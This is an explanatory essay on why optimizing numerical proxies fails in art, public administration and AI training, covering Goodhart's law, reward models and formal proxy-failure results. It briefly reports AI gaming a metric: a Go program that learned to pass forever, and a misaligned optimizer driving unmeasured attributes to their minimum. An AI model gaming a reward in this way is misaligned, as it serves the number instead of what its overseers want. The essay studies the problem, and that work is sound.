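# Why numerical proxies fail when AI optimizes art or bureaucracy

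## What does the argument say, and why does an optimizer need a number?

Optimization means searching many possible options for the one that scores highest or lowest on some number. Engineers optimize the shapes of cars and wind turbines, manufacturers optimize their supply chains, and developers train artificial intelligence (AI) by adjusting a model until a chosen number improves. The method works well when the number is close to what people want, as with the fuel a truck burns on a delivery route. It runs into trouble when the number is a poor measure of what they want, as in art and public administration. People value art for reasons they find hard to state, let alone measure. A public agency usually serves several purposes at once, some of them vague, and the politicians in charge keep revising them.

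A goal is what people want from the work, whether or not anyone can state or measure it. A metric is a rule that gives each outcome a number. A proxy is a metric that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) gives everyday examples: clicks for what readers like, pupils' test scores for good teaching, and arrests for crime. Gaming means raising a metric by means that do not serve the goal. It doesn't require dishonesty, or even a person. In one reimplementation of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, the computer player learned to pass its turn forever wherever the set-up allowed passing.

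### The argument and its premises

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi discuss art and administration together in "AI as Social Technology" (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They criticize the idea that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches people at every kind of decision, could take over the work of government offices. Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier had argued in 2025 that AGI might carry out administrative tasks efficiently and weigh trade-offs without emotion, though at some risk to liberty. A cruder version of this idea circulated around DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the American civil service. One of the two essayists asked a person close to DOGE whether firing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it did not matter,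 since AGI would arrive in 2026 and make most of the posts unnecessary.

Farrell and Shalizi reply that optimization requires quantified metrics, and that these may fit the underlying goal badly. They borrow an illustration from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in which Netflix researchers try to train systems to make "good art" by optimizing hours of engagement. Then they add that it may be harder still to optimize a bureaucracy towards Donald Trump's goals, because those goals are so chaotic and changeable. The passage is short and packs in several claims that can be true or false separately:

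1. An optimizer needs a quantified metric.
2. The metrics available for a goal such as good art may match it poorly.
3. Raising a poorly matched metric can leave the goal unserved, or damage it.
4. A government's aims can shift so much that they are harder to optimize for than good art.
5. Administrators have to choose between goals that share no unit of comparison, and optimization offers no objective way of weighing them.
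6. Language models, the AI systems that produce text, do not get round any of this. A trained language model is not itself an optimizer, and nobody has a general method for measuring how well it balances competing goals, or for improving it at that.

Farrell and Shalizi give these claims very unequal support. The Netflix example is their only support for the claim about damage. They compare Trump's aims to good art in a single hedged sentence, and their only evidence is that the aims change. They put the most weight on the clash between goals, which they call the more basic objection and which would hold even if each goal had a perfect metric. They expect AI to make many bureaucratic processes more efficient and perhaps to automate some completely, but they deny that it can replace bureaucracy wholesale.

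### Options, an objective function and a search

The rest of the argument depends on the claim that an optimizer needs a number. Phil Tinline's *The Cult of Optimization*, in The Ideas Letter, defines optimizing as achieving a measurable objective by maximizing or minimizing a given number. The next question is whether the number is necessary or only customary.

An optimization problem has a set of options, an objective function (the number to be made as large or as small as possible) and a search for the option that scores best. George Dantzig, who created linear programming (a method for planning under many constraints), gives the standard small example in *Linear Programming* (2002). A planner must assign 70 men to 70 jobs, one man to each job. Each pairing of man *i* with job *j* yields a benefit v(i, j), so the planner starts with a table of 70 × 70 = 4,900 benefits. The objective function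 is the sum of the 70 benefits in a plan, and the best plan has the largest sum.

A case with two men and two jobs shows why the sum is useful. Suppose the first man is worth 8 units in job one and 5 in job two, while the second is worth 6 and 1. A sensible-looking rule of thumb is to send the first man to the job he does best, which gives 8 + 1 = 9. The other plan gives 5 + 6 = 11, so comparing the sums shows that the rule loses two units.

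With 70 men, there are 70 factorial possible plans, more than 10^100, which is too many to check one by one. Dantzig points out that a computer examining a billion plans a second since the Big Bang would still not have finished. His simplex method finds the best plan without checking them all. Geometrically, the permitted plans form a many-sided solid, and the method moves along its edges from one corner to a better one until no neighbouring corner improves the score. On a modern computer this takes a split second.

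Any such search works by comparing each plan with the best one found so far, and these comparisons must be consistent. If a committee prefers plan A to plan B, B to C, and C to A, a search that always moves to the preferred plan will go from A to C to B and back to A, and never stop. A search that considers each plan only once will stop, but its result will depend on the order in which it considers them. So the optimizer needs a consistent ranking, in which, for any two options, either one is better or they tie, and no preferences run in a circle.

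A consistent ranking of a finite list is already a number in disguise. Give each option a score equal to the number of options on the list that it is at least as good as, counting itself. Better options then always get higher scores, and tied options get equal ones. The scores record order and nothing more; an option with a score of 10 is not twice as good as one with a score of 5. (There are exceptions when the options form a continuum. A ranking that puts safety first and uses cost only to break ties cannot be written as one real number if both vary continuously. Computers work with finitely many options, so this seldom matters in practice.)

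Optimization strictly requires only a consistent ranking, and some search procedures use only "better" and "worse", so the claim that it requires a quantified metric is a little too strong. But a number is hard to avoid because real problems are so large. No official can rank 10^100 plans by hand. Dantzig's objective function can rank them all from a table of 4,900 entries, because it computes any plan's score by adding up the scores of its parts. Adding scores assumes that one unit gained in one job makes up for one unit lost in another, which matters a good deal when the quantities being added are rival political goals.

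### What planners did before they had one

Large organizations managed for a long time without objective functions. George Dantzig saw this at the US Air Force, where he worked on planning during the Second World War. In 1946 two colleagues at the Pentagon challenged him to mechanize the planning by finding a faster way to compute a schedule for deployment, training and supply. *An Interview with George B. Dantzig* (1986), by Donald Albers and Constance Reid, records his account of what he found there.

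Dantzig often heard military planners say "Our goal is to win the war", and in business the goal was to make a profit. But he could find no direct relationship between these stated goals and the actions people took to reach them. Planners chose actions by following ground rules that some leader had laid down. Dantzig was scathing about leaders who claimed to have considered all the alternatives, since no one could have looked at more than a tiny fraction of them. His own first model had no objective function either. He tried for a while to add ground rules for choosing among the feasible plans, but by mid-1947 he had replaced them with an explicit quantity to maximize.

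Dantzig believed that the lack of interest in optimization before 1947 was due chiefly to a lack of computing power. In his account, planners did not state broad goals explicitly because they had no means of acting on them.

Dantzig gave this account about four decades after the event, and it describes the practice his own invention displaced, so it deserves some caution. Tinline, who retells the story, thinks governments could learn from Dantzig's insistence on a clear objective but finds his view of leadership too negative, and would rather have a leader's judgement than an algorithm in the less calculable parts of life. Dantzig also does not address the fact that the objective function connected actions to a number but did not connect that number to winning the war. In the example of the 70 men, the benefits are given, so someone must have decided what each man is worth in each job before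 the search starts. The gap Dantzig noticed between goal and action mostly moved to between the goal and the objective function, where proxies are used.

When Dantzig first presented linear programming to an audience of eminent economists and statisticians, Harold Hotelling raised a related objection, that the world is nonlinear. John von Neumann replied on Dantzig's behalf that people should use the method if their application satisfies its axioms and not otherwise. Dantzig later agreed that the world is nonlinear but maintained that linear inequalities approximate most of the relations planners meet. Von Neumann's condition applies to the objective as well as the constraints. A planner who maximizes the wrong quantity gets an exact solution to a different problem from the one they meant to solve.

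### Where AI training gets its number

In machine learning, the definition of training includes a number to reduce. Thomas and Uminsky quote a standard textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, which describes training a neural network as finding parameters θ that significantly reduce a cost function J(θ). The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and the cost, also called the loss, measures how badly the network is doing.

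In its first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. If the model gave probability *p* to the piece that came next, the loss on that prediction is −ln *p*. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1, so confident mistakes produce large losses. The training procedure calculates, for every parameter, which way a small change would lower the average loss, and shifts all the parameters slightly in that direction. This requires a quantity that varies smoothly with each parameter, so a ranking of finished models would be of little use.

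Other training uses a reward, a number given after the model has acted. A written rule can set that number when the model wins a game, for example, or produces a computer program that passes its tests. Nobody can write down such a rule for a helpful answer or a well-made paragraph, so developers collect human judgements, usually by showing a person two outputs and asking which is better.

It may seem that such comparisons dispense with numbers. The people who judge give none; they only choose. But training needs a score for millions of new outputs that no one has compared with anything, and developers get it by fitting a reward model, a second network that takes an output and returns a score *r*. The link between choices and scores is usually a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

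P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose output A has a score of 2 and output B a score of 1. Then r(B) − r(A) = −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the predicted chance that a person picks A is 1/1.37, or about 73 percent. Equal scores give 50 percent. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it.

To fit the reward model, developers use the formula in reverse, working from people's choices to the scores. If the person in this example chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the person chose B, the loss is about 1.31, and training will push the two scores closer together or reverse their order. After many thousands of choices, the reward model's scores reproduce the recorded preferences as closely as they can, and the model can also score outputs that weren't in the training data. Developers then train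 the language model to produce outputs that score higher. A newer method, direct preference optimization, leaves out the separate reward model but still turns choices into a number, because it minimizes a loss built on the same formula.

The formula loses some information about people's preferences. It can only express a consistent ranking, so if people prefer A to B 73 percent of the time and B to C 73 percent of the time, it has to predict that they will prefer A to C 88 percent of the time. If 73 percent in fact prefer C to A, the preferences form a circle, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the reward model treats the three outputs as interchangeable. The formula also hides disagreement. A gap of 1 between the scores for A and B can come from a hundred people who each waver and pick A 73 percent of the time, or from a hundred people of whom 73 always want A and 27 always want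 B. The optimizer gets the same score in both cases, although the difference would matter to a politician.

All of this concerns training. Farrell and Shalizi say that optimizers adjust a language model's parameters, but that this does not make the finished model an optimizer. A model that follows written instructions might therefore depend on metrics differently from the procedure that trained it.

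### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The worry that a number becomes unreliable when people use it to make decisions is older than any of these systems, and its best-known version comes from central banking. Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968. According to his *Whither Now?* (1997), the Bank assigned him to estimate the British demand for money, which is how much money people hold given their incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked quite stable, both for narrow money and for a broader measure that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this finding as one argument for abolishing its direct limits on lending, because if the relationship was dependable, interest rates alone could control the amount of money.

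The new policy took effect in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years of Goodhart estimating it. Critics blamed lax policy. Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the change of regime, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering better rates, until some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it again. The relationship for narrow money, which the Bank had not preferred as its indicator, held up. He noticed that such relationships were becoming unreliable in most developed countries, and that the worst failure almost always involved the definition of money the central bank had chosen to watch.

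Goodhart turned that observation into a joking footnote in *Problems of monetary management* (1975), a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original: a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it for control. When Goodhart recalled the line in 1997, he left out "tend to", which made the claim stronger. The original wording fits the evidence better. The contrast between the chosen and the neglected measures of money is suggestive, but the Bank of England lifted its lending controls in the same period, so we cannot use the British case to separate the effect of relying on an indicator from the effect of changing the rules around it.

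Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who helped found the field of public programme evaluation, independently reached a similar idea outside monetary policy. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he presented in Hungary in May 1974, he wrote that the more a quantitative social indicator is used in decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to distort the process it is meant to track. One of his examples, recounted in the article *Campbell's Law*, is the share of crimes that a police force solves. Officers can raise it by failing to record complaints, or by pressing suspects to confess to crimes they did not commit in return for a plea bargain.

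Campbell's claim goes further than Goodhart's. Goodhart described an indicator that stops being informative, which is bad for whoever relies on it but need not make anything else worse. Campbell described damage to the work itself, such as false confessions, which are harmful even apart from making the clearance rate less informative. To show that optimizing a proxy is worse than useless, Farrell and Shalizi need something like Campbell's claim.

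The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence most people now quote as Goodhart's law. In a 1997 discussion of audit in British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Thomas and Uminsky apply her wording to deep learning, where a measure is the target by definition, and infer that AI heightens the risks of relying on metrics. The risk is real, but Strathern's sentence is too sweeping to establish it. The loss on predicting text is a target from the first step of training, and language models have become far more useful as developers have driven it down, so making a number the target does not by itself ruin it. Whether the number remains useful must depend heavily on how far it departs from the goal and how strongly it is optimized.

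## Why do the available numbers leave out so much?

A number can miss the goal before anyone optimizes or games it, because of the way institutions collect data. C. Thi Nguyen, who told the Netflix story about engagement hours, explains why in *The Limits of Data* (2024), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. He argues that large datasets would leave out certain kinds of information even if analysts corrected every sampling bias and everyone involved were honest, because many different people have to collect the data and strangers have to be able to use it.

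### Information for strangers

Nguyen writes several paragraphs of comments on every student essay and also gives it a letter grade. He fits the comments to the student, discussing originality with one who tries to be original and concentrating on the writing for one who hopes to become a journalist. He can also refer to conversations in class that an outsider wouldn't follow. The grade leaves all of this out, but people outside the class can understand it. A dean can average thousands of grades, and an admissions officer can sort applicants by them, but neither can do much with thousands of pages of comments.

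Combining several marks into one number loses information. Suppose a teacher marks essays out of ten for originality and for rigour, then averages the two marks. An essay with 9 for originality and 5 for rigour gets a 7, and so does one with 5 for originality and 9 for rigour, so nobody can recover the two marks from the average. If the teacher counts rigour twice, the first essay drops to 6.3 and the second rises to 7.7. The ranking therefore depends on a choice of weights that is hidden from a dean who sees only the final marks.

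Nguyen finds the same tradeoff in a history of land measurement, which he takes from Theodore Porter's 1995 book *Trust in Numbers*. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was the amount of land that would support an average family, so an assessor had to know the soil, the fish in the rivers, the deer in the woods and how a drought would affect them all. Distant officials could not check such a judgement, so centralized governments moved to acres. Suppose a family can live on 40 acres in a fertile valley but needs 160 on dry upland. If a king grants 80 acres to one soldier in the valley and 80 to another on the upland, the first can feed two families and the second only half of one.

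Language models weaken one part of this argument because they can now read and summarize thousands of written comments. But a dean who wants to compare departments still needs someone to choose a common set of headings for the summaries.

### Whose categories?

Data can only be added up if everyone sorts it into the same categories. If each person described their race on the American census in their own words, officials could not easily total the answers. The census therefore offers a short list, on which Korean, Chinese, Filipino and Khmer people all count as Asian, so the totals distinguish them from people in other categories but not from one another. Nguyen draws here on Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, who studied the history of classification systems and described this sorting as a kind of deliberate forgetting.

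Bowker and Star's best example is the International Classification of Diseases, which governments use to compile statistics on deaths. It has separate entries for falls from a bed, a chair, a wheelchair, a commode and playground equipment, but only two for falls in the countryside, one for cliffs and one for everything else, including haystacks and trees. Its designers evidently cared more about accidents in towns.

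Nguyen concludes that every classification serves some group's interests, which is a little strong because some limits are merely practical. Early death records, for example, could list only as many causes as the form had lines. But a category can shape decisions long after everyone has forgotten why it exists, and machine learning extends its influence. Nguyen cites a case, discussed by Sina Fazelpour and David Danks, in which developers trained algorithms to predict "student success". Administrators set the targets and chose measures such as graduation and drop-out rates, though students might have chosen mental health or a rich social life. The developers could train only on what someone had already recorded, and Nguyen adds that there are no large datasets from which an algorithm could learn to predict which students will become wiser or more curious through their education.

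### Repeatable is not the same as accurate

Large institutions also prefer procedures that any trained employee can carry out with about the same result. Nguyen calls this mechanical objectivity, and his clearest example is the limit on alcohol for drivers. The limit is meant to stop people who are too drunk to drive safely. Some people reach that point below a blood alcohol level of 0.08% and others only above it, so the limit misses some impaired drivers and catches some who are fine. Lowering it would catch more of both. The police use it anyway, because two officers with breathalyzers will get roughly the same reading, while two officers judging impairment by eye may not agree.

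The arts offer a worse case than the breathalyzer, which at least measures something closely related to the goal. Congress created the National Endowment for the Arts in 1965 to support projects of artistic excellence, and recognizing excellence takes expertise that does not carry over from one form to another. A jazz critic, for example, has no special insight into independent video games. Nguyen reports an account by the sociologist Jennifer Lena in which Congress, worried about nepotism and corruption in the agency's grants, imposed a form of accountability that replaced expert knowledge with a measure anyone could understand, ticket sales. But ticket sales can be high for poor art and very low for fine experimental work. Nguyen doesn't date the change or explain how much weight ticket sales carried beside expert opinion, so the case is better evidence of the kind of measure legislators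 find convenient than of any damage to American art.

Sometimes a convenient measure gets worse as the problem it is meant to track improves. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found that international efforts against sex trafficking relied on a US State Department report that judged countries by their convictions of traffickers. As Nguyen retells it, a country that reduced poverty would probably also reduce trafficking, have fewer traffickers to convict, and look as if it were failing. The measure would mislead without anyone cheating or trying to raise it. This assumes the measure is the number of convictions, since the share of prosecutions that succeed would not have to fall.

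### Value capture

People can allow for a crude number's faults as long as they remember what it stands for. In *Value Capture* (2024), Nguyen describes how they forget. A relative of his went on holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends skipped the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily targets. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

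Value capture, as he defines it, has three parts. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings, often an institution, offer a simplified version of those values, such as a score. That version comes to dominate their decisions, and they don't adapt it to their circumstances. They may consent to this. Someone who counts steps to get healthier has not been captured if, after a few months, they ask whether they feel any better, because they are still judging the proxy by the goal. Capture can also be partial. An academic may sincerely say she cares about truth, yet judge each of her articles by its citations.

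Nguyen's main evidence is a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before US News & World Report began ranking the schools, applicants had to compare institutions with different missions, which made many of them think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most applicants aimed for the highest-ranked school that would admit them. Schools that kept to an unusual mission, such as serving poor communities nearby, fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants. Nguyen argues that administrators could chase the ranking under pressure without changing their own values, but that most students seemed to care about the ranking itself. The inference about students is less certain than the finding about schools, because it relies on what applicants wrote to each other online. Employers care about rankings too, so an applicant who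 talks only about rank may just be thinking about jobs.

The Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking of countries by quality of life, is a clearer example because a higher rank brings no concrete reward. According to Merry, its creators published it with a long report warning that the ranking was a gross simplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked to raise their rank.

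An official who games a target knows that the goal is something else, but value capture stops people from noticing the gap between the metric and the goal, so they will not correct for it. Nguyen doubts that better metrics would solve this, because institutions need metrics to be narrow, fixed and the same everywhere, which stops people from adapting them to their own lives.

Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) contrasts this with scoring in games. According to Publishers Weekly's review, scoring systems help players to be creative but produce rigid policies and distorted values in institutions. One likely reason is that a game has no separate goal that the score could fail to capture. The book opens with Nguyen's experience of journal rankings, which the 99% Invisible episode *The Score* also recounts. Nobody told him to care about the rankings, but he came to assume that success in philosophy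 meant climbing them, and he grew so bored with his own writing that he nearly left the profession.

### Do proxies fail, or were they never translations?

Nguyen's argument leaves open whether a goal such as good art has a correct measure that institutions cannot collect, or no correct measure at all. A dispute in the journal Behavioral and Brain Sciences depends on the answer. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) treat proxy failure as one phenomenon that can occur in any system with a goal, from brains to governments. Their opening case is Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials who feared plague paid for dead rats and later for rats' tails. Residents delivered thousands of tails. Then rats without tails appeared in the streets, and some residents were found to be breeding rats for the bounty. When the officials ended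 the scheme, the breeders released their rats and the rat population surged.

On this account, anyone pursuing a complicated goal will need a proxy. The officials could not count the rats continuously or foresee everything people might do for a bounty. Anyone who has to choose consistently among options also needs something that works like a single score, for the same reasons that apply to optimizers. Once rewards depend on the proxy, and people can raise it in ways that don't serve the goal, there is pressure for the proxy to diverge from the goal. John and colleagues call this divergence proxy failure, and add that the pressure does not always cause it and that the failure may be only partial.

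José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, a social psychologist in Madrid, thinks this blame is misplaced. In *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies* (2024), he argues that most proxies neither fail nor succeed, because they are "impossible translations" of abstract goals that have several meanings. He accepts that proxies can fail where a goal is easy to test, as with medical checks for death, or where rules define success, as with checkmate. But societies have translated liberty, justice and safety into many different measures, and he sees no single right one for any of them. A bad translation does not bring an institution down, either. Churches have lasted for many centuries although observing the rites plainly does not make everyone holy. People can keep up the illusion that they are achieving the goal, which he thinks is easier when the goal is abstract.

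He reads the Hanoi story the same way. He suggests that the officials' real aim was to build an ideal France in Asia, with sewers that suited rats perfectly in a tropical climate, and that the bounty was one part of this impossible project. This is his least convincing example, because reducing the number of rats was a definite goal, which the officials could have met or missed whatever their larger aim. The bounty itself also gave people a reason to breed rats. John and colleagues reply to such objections in general by saying that a proxy fails only relative to a chosen goal, and that a system need not have one correct goal.

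That reply works well for rats but less well for art or justice, where people disagree about which goal to choose. The two diagnoses also call for different remedies. If the proxy is at fault, people can look for better ones. Heather Browning and Walter Veit, in another commentary on the same article, describe how animal welfare scientists long relied on signs of stress, such as heart rate and hormone levels, and so overlooked whether animals were having any good experiences. They recommend using several measures, each covering a different part of welfare. But if a goal has no settled meaning, choosing a measure also means choosing the goal, and people still have to make that choice however many measures they add. One practical test is whether competent judges agree about particular cases without looking at the number. If they do, there is a goal that the proxy can fail to capture, but if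 they keep disagreeing, Fernández-Dols has the better description.

### What crude numbers are good for

Expert judgement is still open to corruption. Congress had a reason to worry about arts grants, since an expert who funds a friend can always say that the friend's work is excellent, and an outsider cannot easily prove otherwise, whereas anyone can check ticket sales. Nguyen calls public data a powerful tool against bias and corruption, and admits that trusting local experts can let corruption in. The biologist David Haig, who also commented on the article by John and colleagues, says that clear criteria make it harder for the people in charge to choose corruptly but easier for the people being assessed to play to the criteria. In his own teaching, weaker students press for detailed marking schemes that would limit his freedom of judgement.

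Using a number can also hide discretion instead of removing it. Nguyen quotes Porter's remark that "quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". Somebody still chose ticket sales over reviews, and that choice favours some artists over others. But critics can at least attack it because it is a single public choice, whereas a panel makes hundreds of choices in private.

Some goals are worth a rigid common measure. Nguyen's examples are cutting carbon emissions and raising vaccination rates, where millions of people have to work towards the same thing and local differences matter less. He sees much less to gain from a shared measure of musical value. He has also seen shared targets leave out something he valued. When the humanities departments at his university joined forces against budget cuts, they agreed to push for 5 percent more faculty posts and, over the longer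 term, a 20 percent increase in the representation of people of colour. The members meant well and set the targets themselves, but they left out creativity, which Nguyen would have liked to include, because nobody could think how successive committees would track it.

Arts funding is awkward because it needs both public accountability and specialized judgement, but an agency can handle the two separately. If the worry is nepotism, the agency could publish how often its grants go to people with ties to the panel that awarded them. This figure would be crude, but it would measure the suspected abuse, and experts would still judge the art.

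## When does raising a proxy stop serving the goal?

Exam marks and ticket sales are incomplete proxies, but raising them can still be worthwhile. A pupil whose mark rises from 40 to 70 percent has almost certainly learned something. If the mark stops tracking what the pupil knows, it usually does so later, when someone tries harder to raise it. Whether that happens depends on how the proxy differs from the goal and what the optimizer can change, and researchers have worked out several cases exactly.

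### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimization can break the link between a proxy and a goal.

Regressional Goodhart is the most basic form of Goodhart's law. Inexact proxies contain some error, so picking the highest scorers also selects for luck. The pupil with the top exam mark is probably good but probably also had a good day, and will tend to do a little worse next time.

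Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization pushes the proxy to values where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge that is accurate on ordinary days may read too low in a storm it was not built for, so its readings no longer predict the damage.

Causal Goodhart happens when an intervention raises the proxy without advancing the goal. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' marks by altering them, which does not help the pupils learn.

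Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. In Hanoi, for example, people bred rats to collect the bounty and had no interest in ridding the city of them.

Several of these often occur together. Regressional Goodhart affects every imperfect proxy, but by itself it only makes the results disappointing.

### Normal errors

Suppose a publisher wants the best manuscript from a pile and picks the one with the highest score from a reader. The score is the proxy, and it equals the manuscript's quality plus an error:

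proxy = goal + error

Error here always means the proxy minus the goal, though some papers use the opposite sign. A positive error therefore means the proxy overrates the manuscript. Suppose quality and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. An average manuscript then has quality 0, and about one in six manuscripts has quality above 1.

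Quality and error each have a variance of 1, and the variances add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal averages 1.54, so the best of 10 manuscripts scores about 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18. Because the two variances are equal, on average half of any score is quality, and the winner's expected quality is 1.09. With 1,000 manuscripts, the highest draw averages 3.24, the winning score is about 4.58, and the expected quality is 2.29.

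The publisher who searches the bigger pile is more disappointed, because the gap between score and quality grows from 1.09 to 2.29, but the chosen manuscript is also twice as good. A publisher who could see quality directly would have found a manuscript with a quality of 3.24. The scoring error therefore lowers the quality of the choice considerably, but the extra search was still worth doing.

For normal distributions in general, the expected goal of a candidate with proxy score *m* is

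*m* × (variance of goal) / (variance of goal + variance of error)

The expected quality of the highest-scoring candidate keeps rising with *m*, however noisy the proxy is. If the error had a variance of 9, quality would account for only a tenth of the variance in scores, but the highest scorer of 1,000 would still have an expected quality about one unit above average.

### Heavy tails

Normal distributions make very large errors almost impossible. An error above 10 would turn up less than once in 10^23 manuscripts. Many real quantities, such as the sizes of cities, have heavy tails, which means extreme values are rare but not nearly that rare. Suppose the reader's errors follow Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose density is proportional to (1 + *x*²/3)^−2. This density is also bell-shaped, but an error above 10 would turn up about once in 1,000 manuscripts.

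| Score | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

With heavy-tailed errors, expected quality peaks at a score a little above 3 and then falls back towards 0, the average for all manuscripts. For example, a manuscript that scores 20 might have quality 2 and an error of 18, or quality 0 and an error of 20. Manuscripts of quality 2 are about 0.14 times as common as those of quality 0. If errors are normal, an error of 18 is more than 10^16 times as likely as one of 20, which easily outweighs the scarcity of good manuscripts. If errors have the heavy tail, an error of 18 is only 1.5 times as likely, so quality 2 remains about a fifth as likely as quality 0, and the score is evidence of an unusually large error but gives very little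 information about quality.

Searching through more manuscripts now leads to a worse choice. The top score among 10 manuscripts is most often between 2 and 4, near the peak, while the top score among 1,000 is usually above 10. The *t* distribution's larger variance of 3 does not cause the decline on its own. If the errors were normal with the same variance, expected quality would be a quarter of the score, however high the score.

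Even so, the publisher never does worse on average than by picking at random. As long as errors are unrelated to quality, higher quality raises a manuscript's score and can only improve its chance of winning. This kind of failure can therefore wipe out the gains from selection, but only a different kind can make winners worse than average.

### Weak and strong forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved general results about when raising a proxy stops serving the goal. They call Goodhart's law weak when raising the proxy further becomes useless for the goal, and strong when it becomes harmful. They test this by keeping only the candidates with the highest proxy scores and checking whether proxy and goal are still correlated among them.

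If goal and error are both normal, the correlation among the top scorers falls to zero extremely slowly, and the expected goal keeps rising. Other cases depend on the tails of the distributions. If the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the expected goal rises to a plateau, which is the weak form. In the strong form, the goal has the same distribution but the error follows a power law, which has a heavier tail. The expected goal then rises, drops sharply, and ends up where it would have been with no selection, while the correlation among the top scorers turns negative along the way.

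A heavy-tailed error alone does not cause this. When goal and error both follow power laws, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If the goal has the heavier tail, the proxy becomes a better guide as selection gets stronger, because an enormous score most likely comes from an enormously good candidate. This could describe fields in which a few successes are far greater than all the others, though someone would have to check that the errors are not equally extreme.

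El-Mhamdi and Hoang also warn that if the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, one should select no more strictly than the top 49 percent, and if it is 0.99, no more strictly than the top 14 percent. These limits would rule out most uses of metrics, but they come from a case where the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law. The publisher with normal errors had a correlation of only 0.71 and could safely pick one manuscript in a thousand. Even when the goal and the error both follow power laws and the error has the heavier tail, the decline can start very late. In one of their examples, it begins only when the selector keeps about one candidate in four million.

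### When the error depends on the goal

A proxy's errors are often related to the goal. For instance, the applicants with the weakest records have the most to gain from exaggerating. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows for this relationship and distinguishes four outcomes as the proxy approaches its limit.

| Form | What happens to the goal |
|---|---|
| None | The goal approaches its maximum, and the proxy stays correlated with it |
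| Benign | The goal approaches its maximum, although the proxy's correlation with it fades to zero among the top scorers |
| Weak | The expected goal stays short of its maximum |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum |

The benign form may look contradictory, but the publisher with normal errors has already met it. Among the very highest scorers the scores are almost identical while quality still varies, so the remaining differences in score are of little use for telling good manuscripts from better ones. The whole group is still far better than average. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that this result survives when goal and error are normal and correlated with each other. If *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance (a measure of how far they move together), the expected goal among candidates scoring above a high threshold *m* is approximately

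*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

They require the goal to vary more than the error. This guarantees that *a* + *c* is positive, so the proxy was positively correlated with the goal to begin with. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.67 if *c* is zero and 0.62 if *c* is 0.3. In this case, dependence between the goal and the error changes only how fast the goal improves.

The outcome is much worse in the second case, where the goal follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and candidates with low goal values tend to have large errors. The expected goal of candidates scoring above *m* then falls roughly as 1/*m*^(*b*−1), where a larger *b* now means a lighter error tail. With *b* = 3, candidates scoring above 10 have an expected goal of about 0.01, a hundredth of the average for a random pick. A lighter tail makes the collapse faster because a large error then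 more reliably indicates a low goal value. This reverses the lesson from independent errors, so the error's tail alone is not enough to judge how safe a proxy is.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed an extreme example in which the expected value of the goal falls without limit as the proxy rises. The proxy's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, so someone who checked only the average and the spread would find nothing wrong. The goal falls because the errors have the heaviest tail for the worst candidates.

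The two papers use the same terms slightly differently. The 2025 paper calls benign what the 2024 paper calls a "very weak" form. The power-law error with a bounded goal is strong in the 2024 paper because the goal declines from its peak, but only weak in the 2025 paper because the goal does not fall to its minimum.

### What the proxy leaves out

The publisher uses the score only to pick a manuscript that already exists. Many optimizers instead change the thing they are scoring, using limited money, time or attention. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a model in which a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of them. More of each attribute is always better, but a shared limit on resources prevents anyone from raising them all indefinitely.

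If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final. This happens even if the machine has no hostility to the omitted attributes. Economists study a similar effect in employees whose bonuses depend on only some of their duties.

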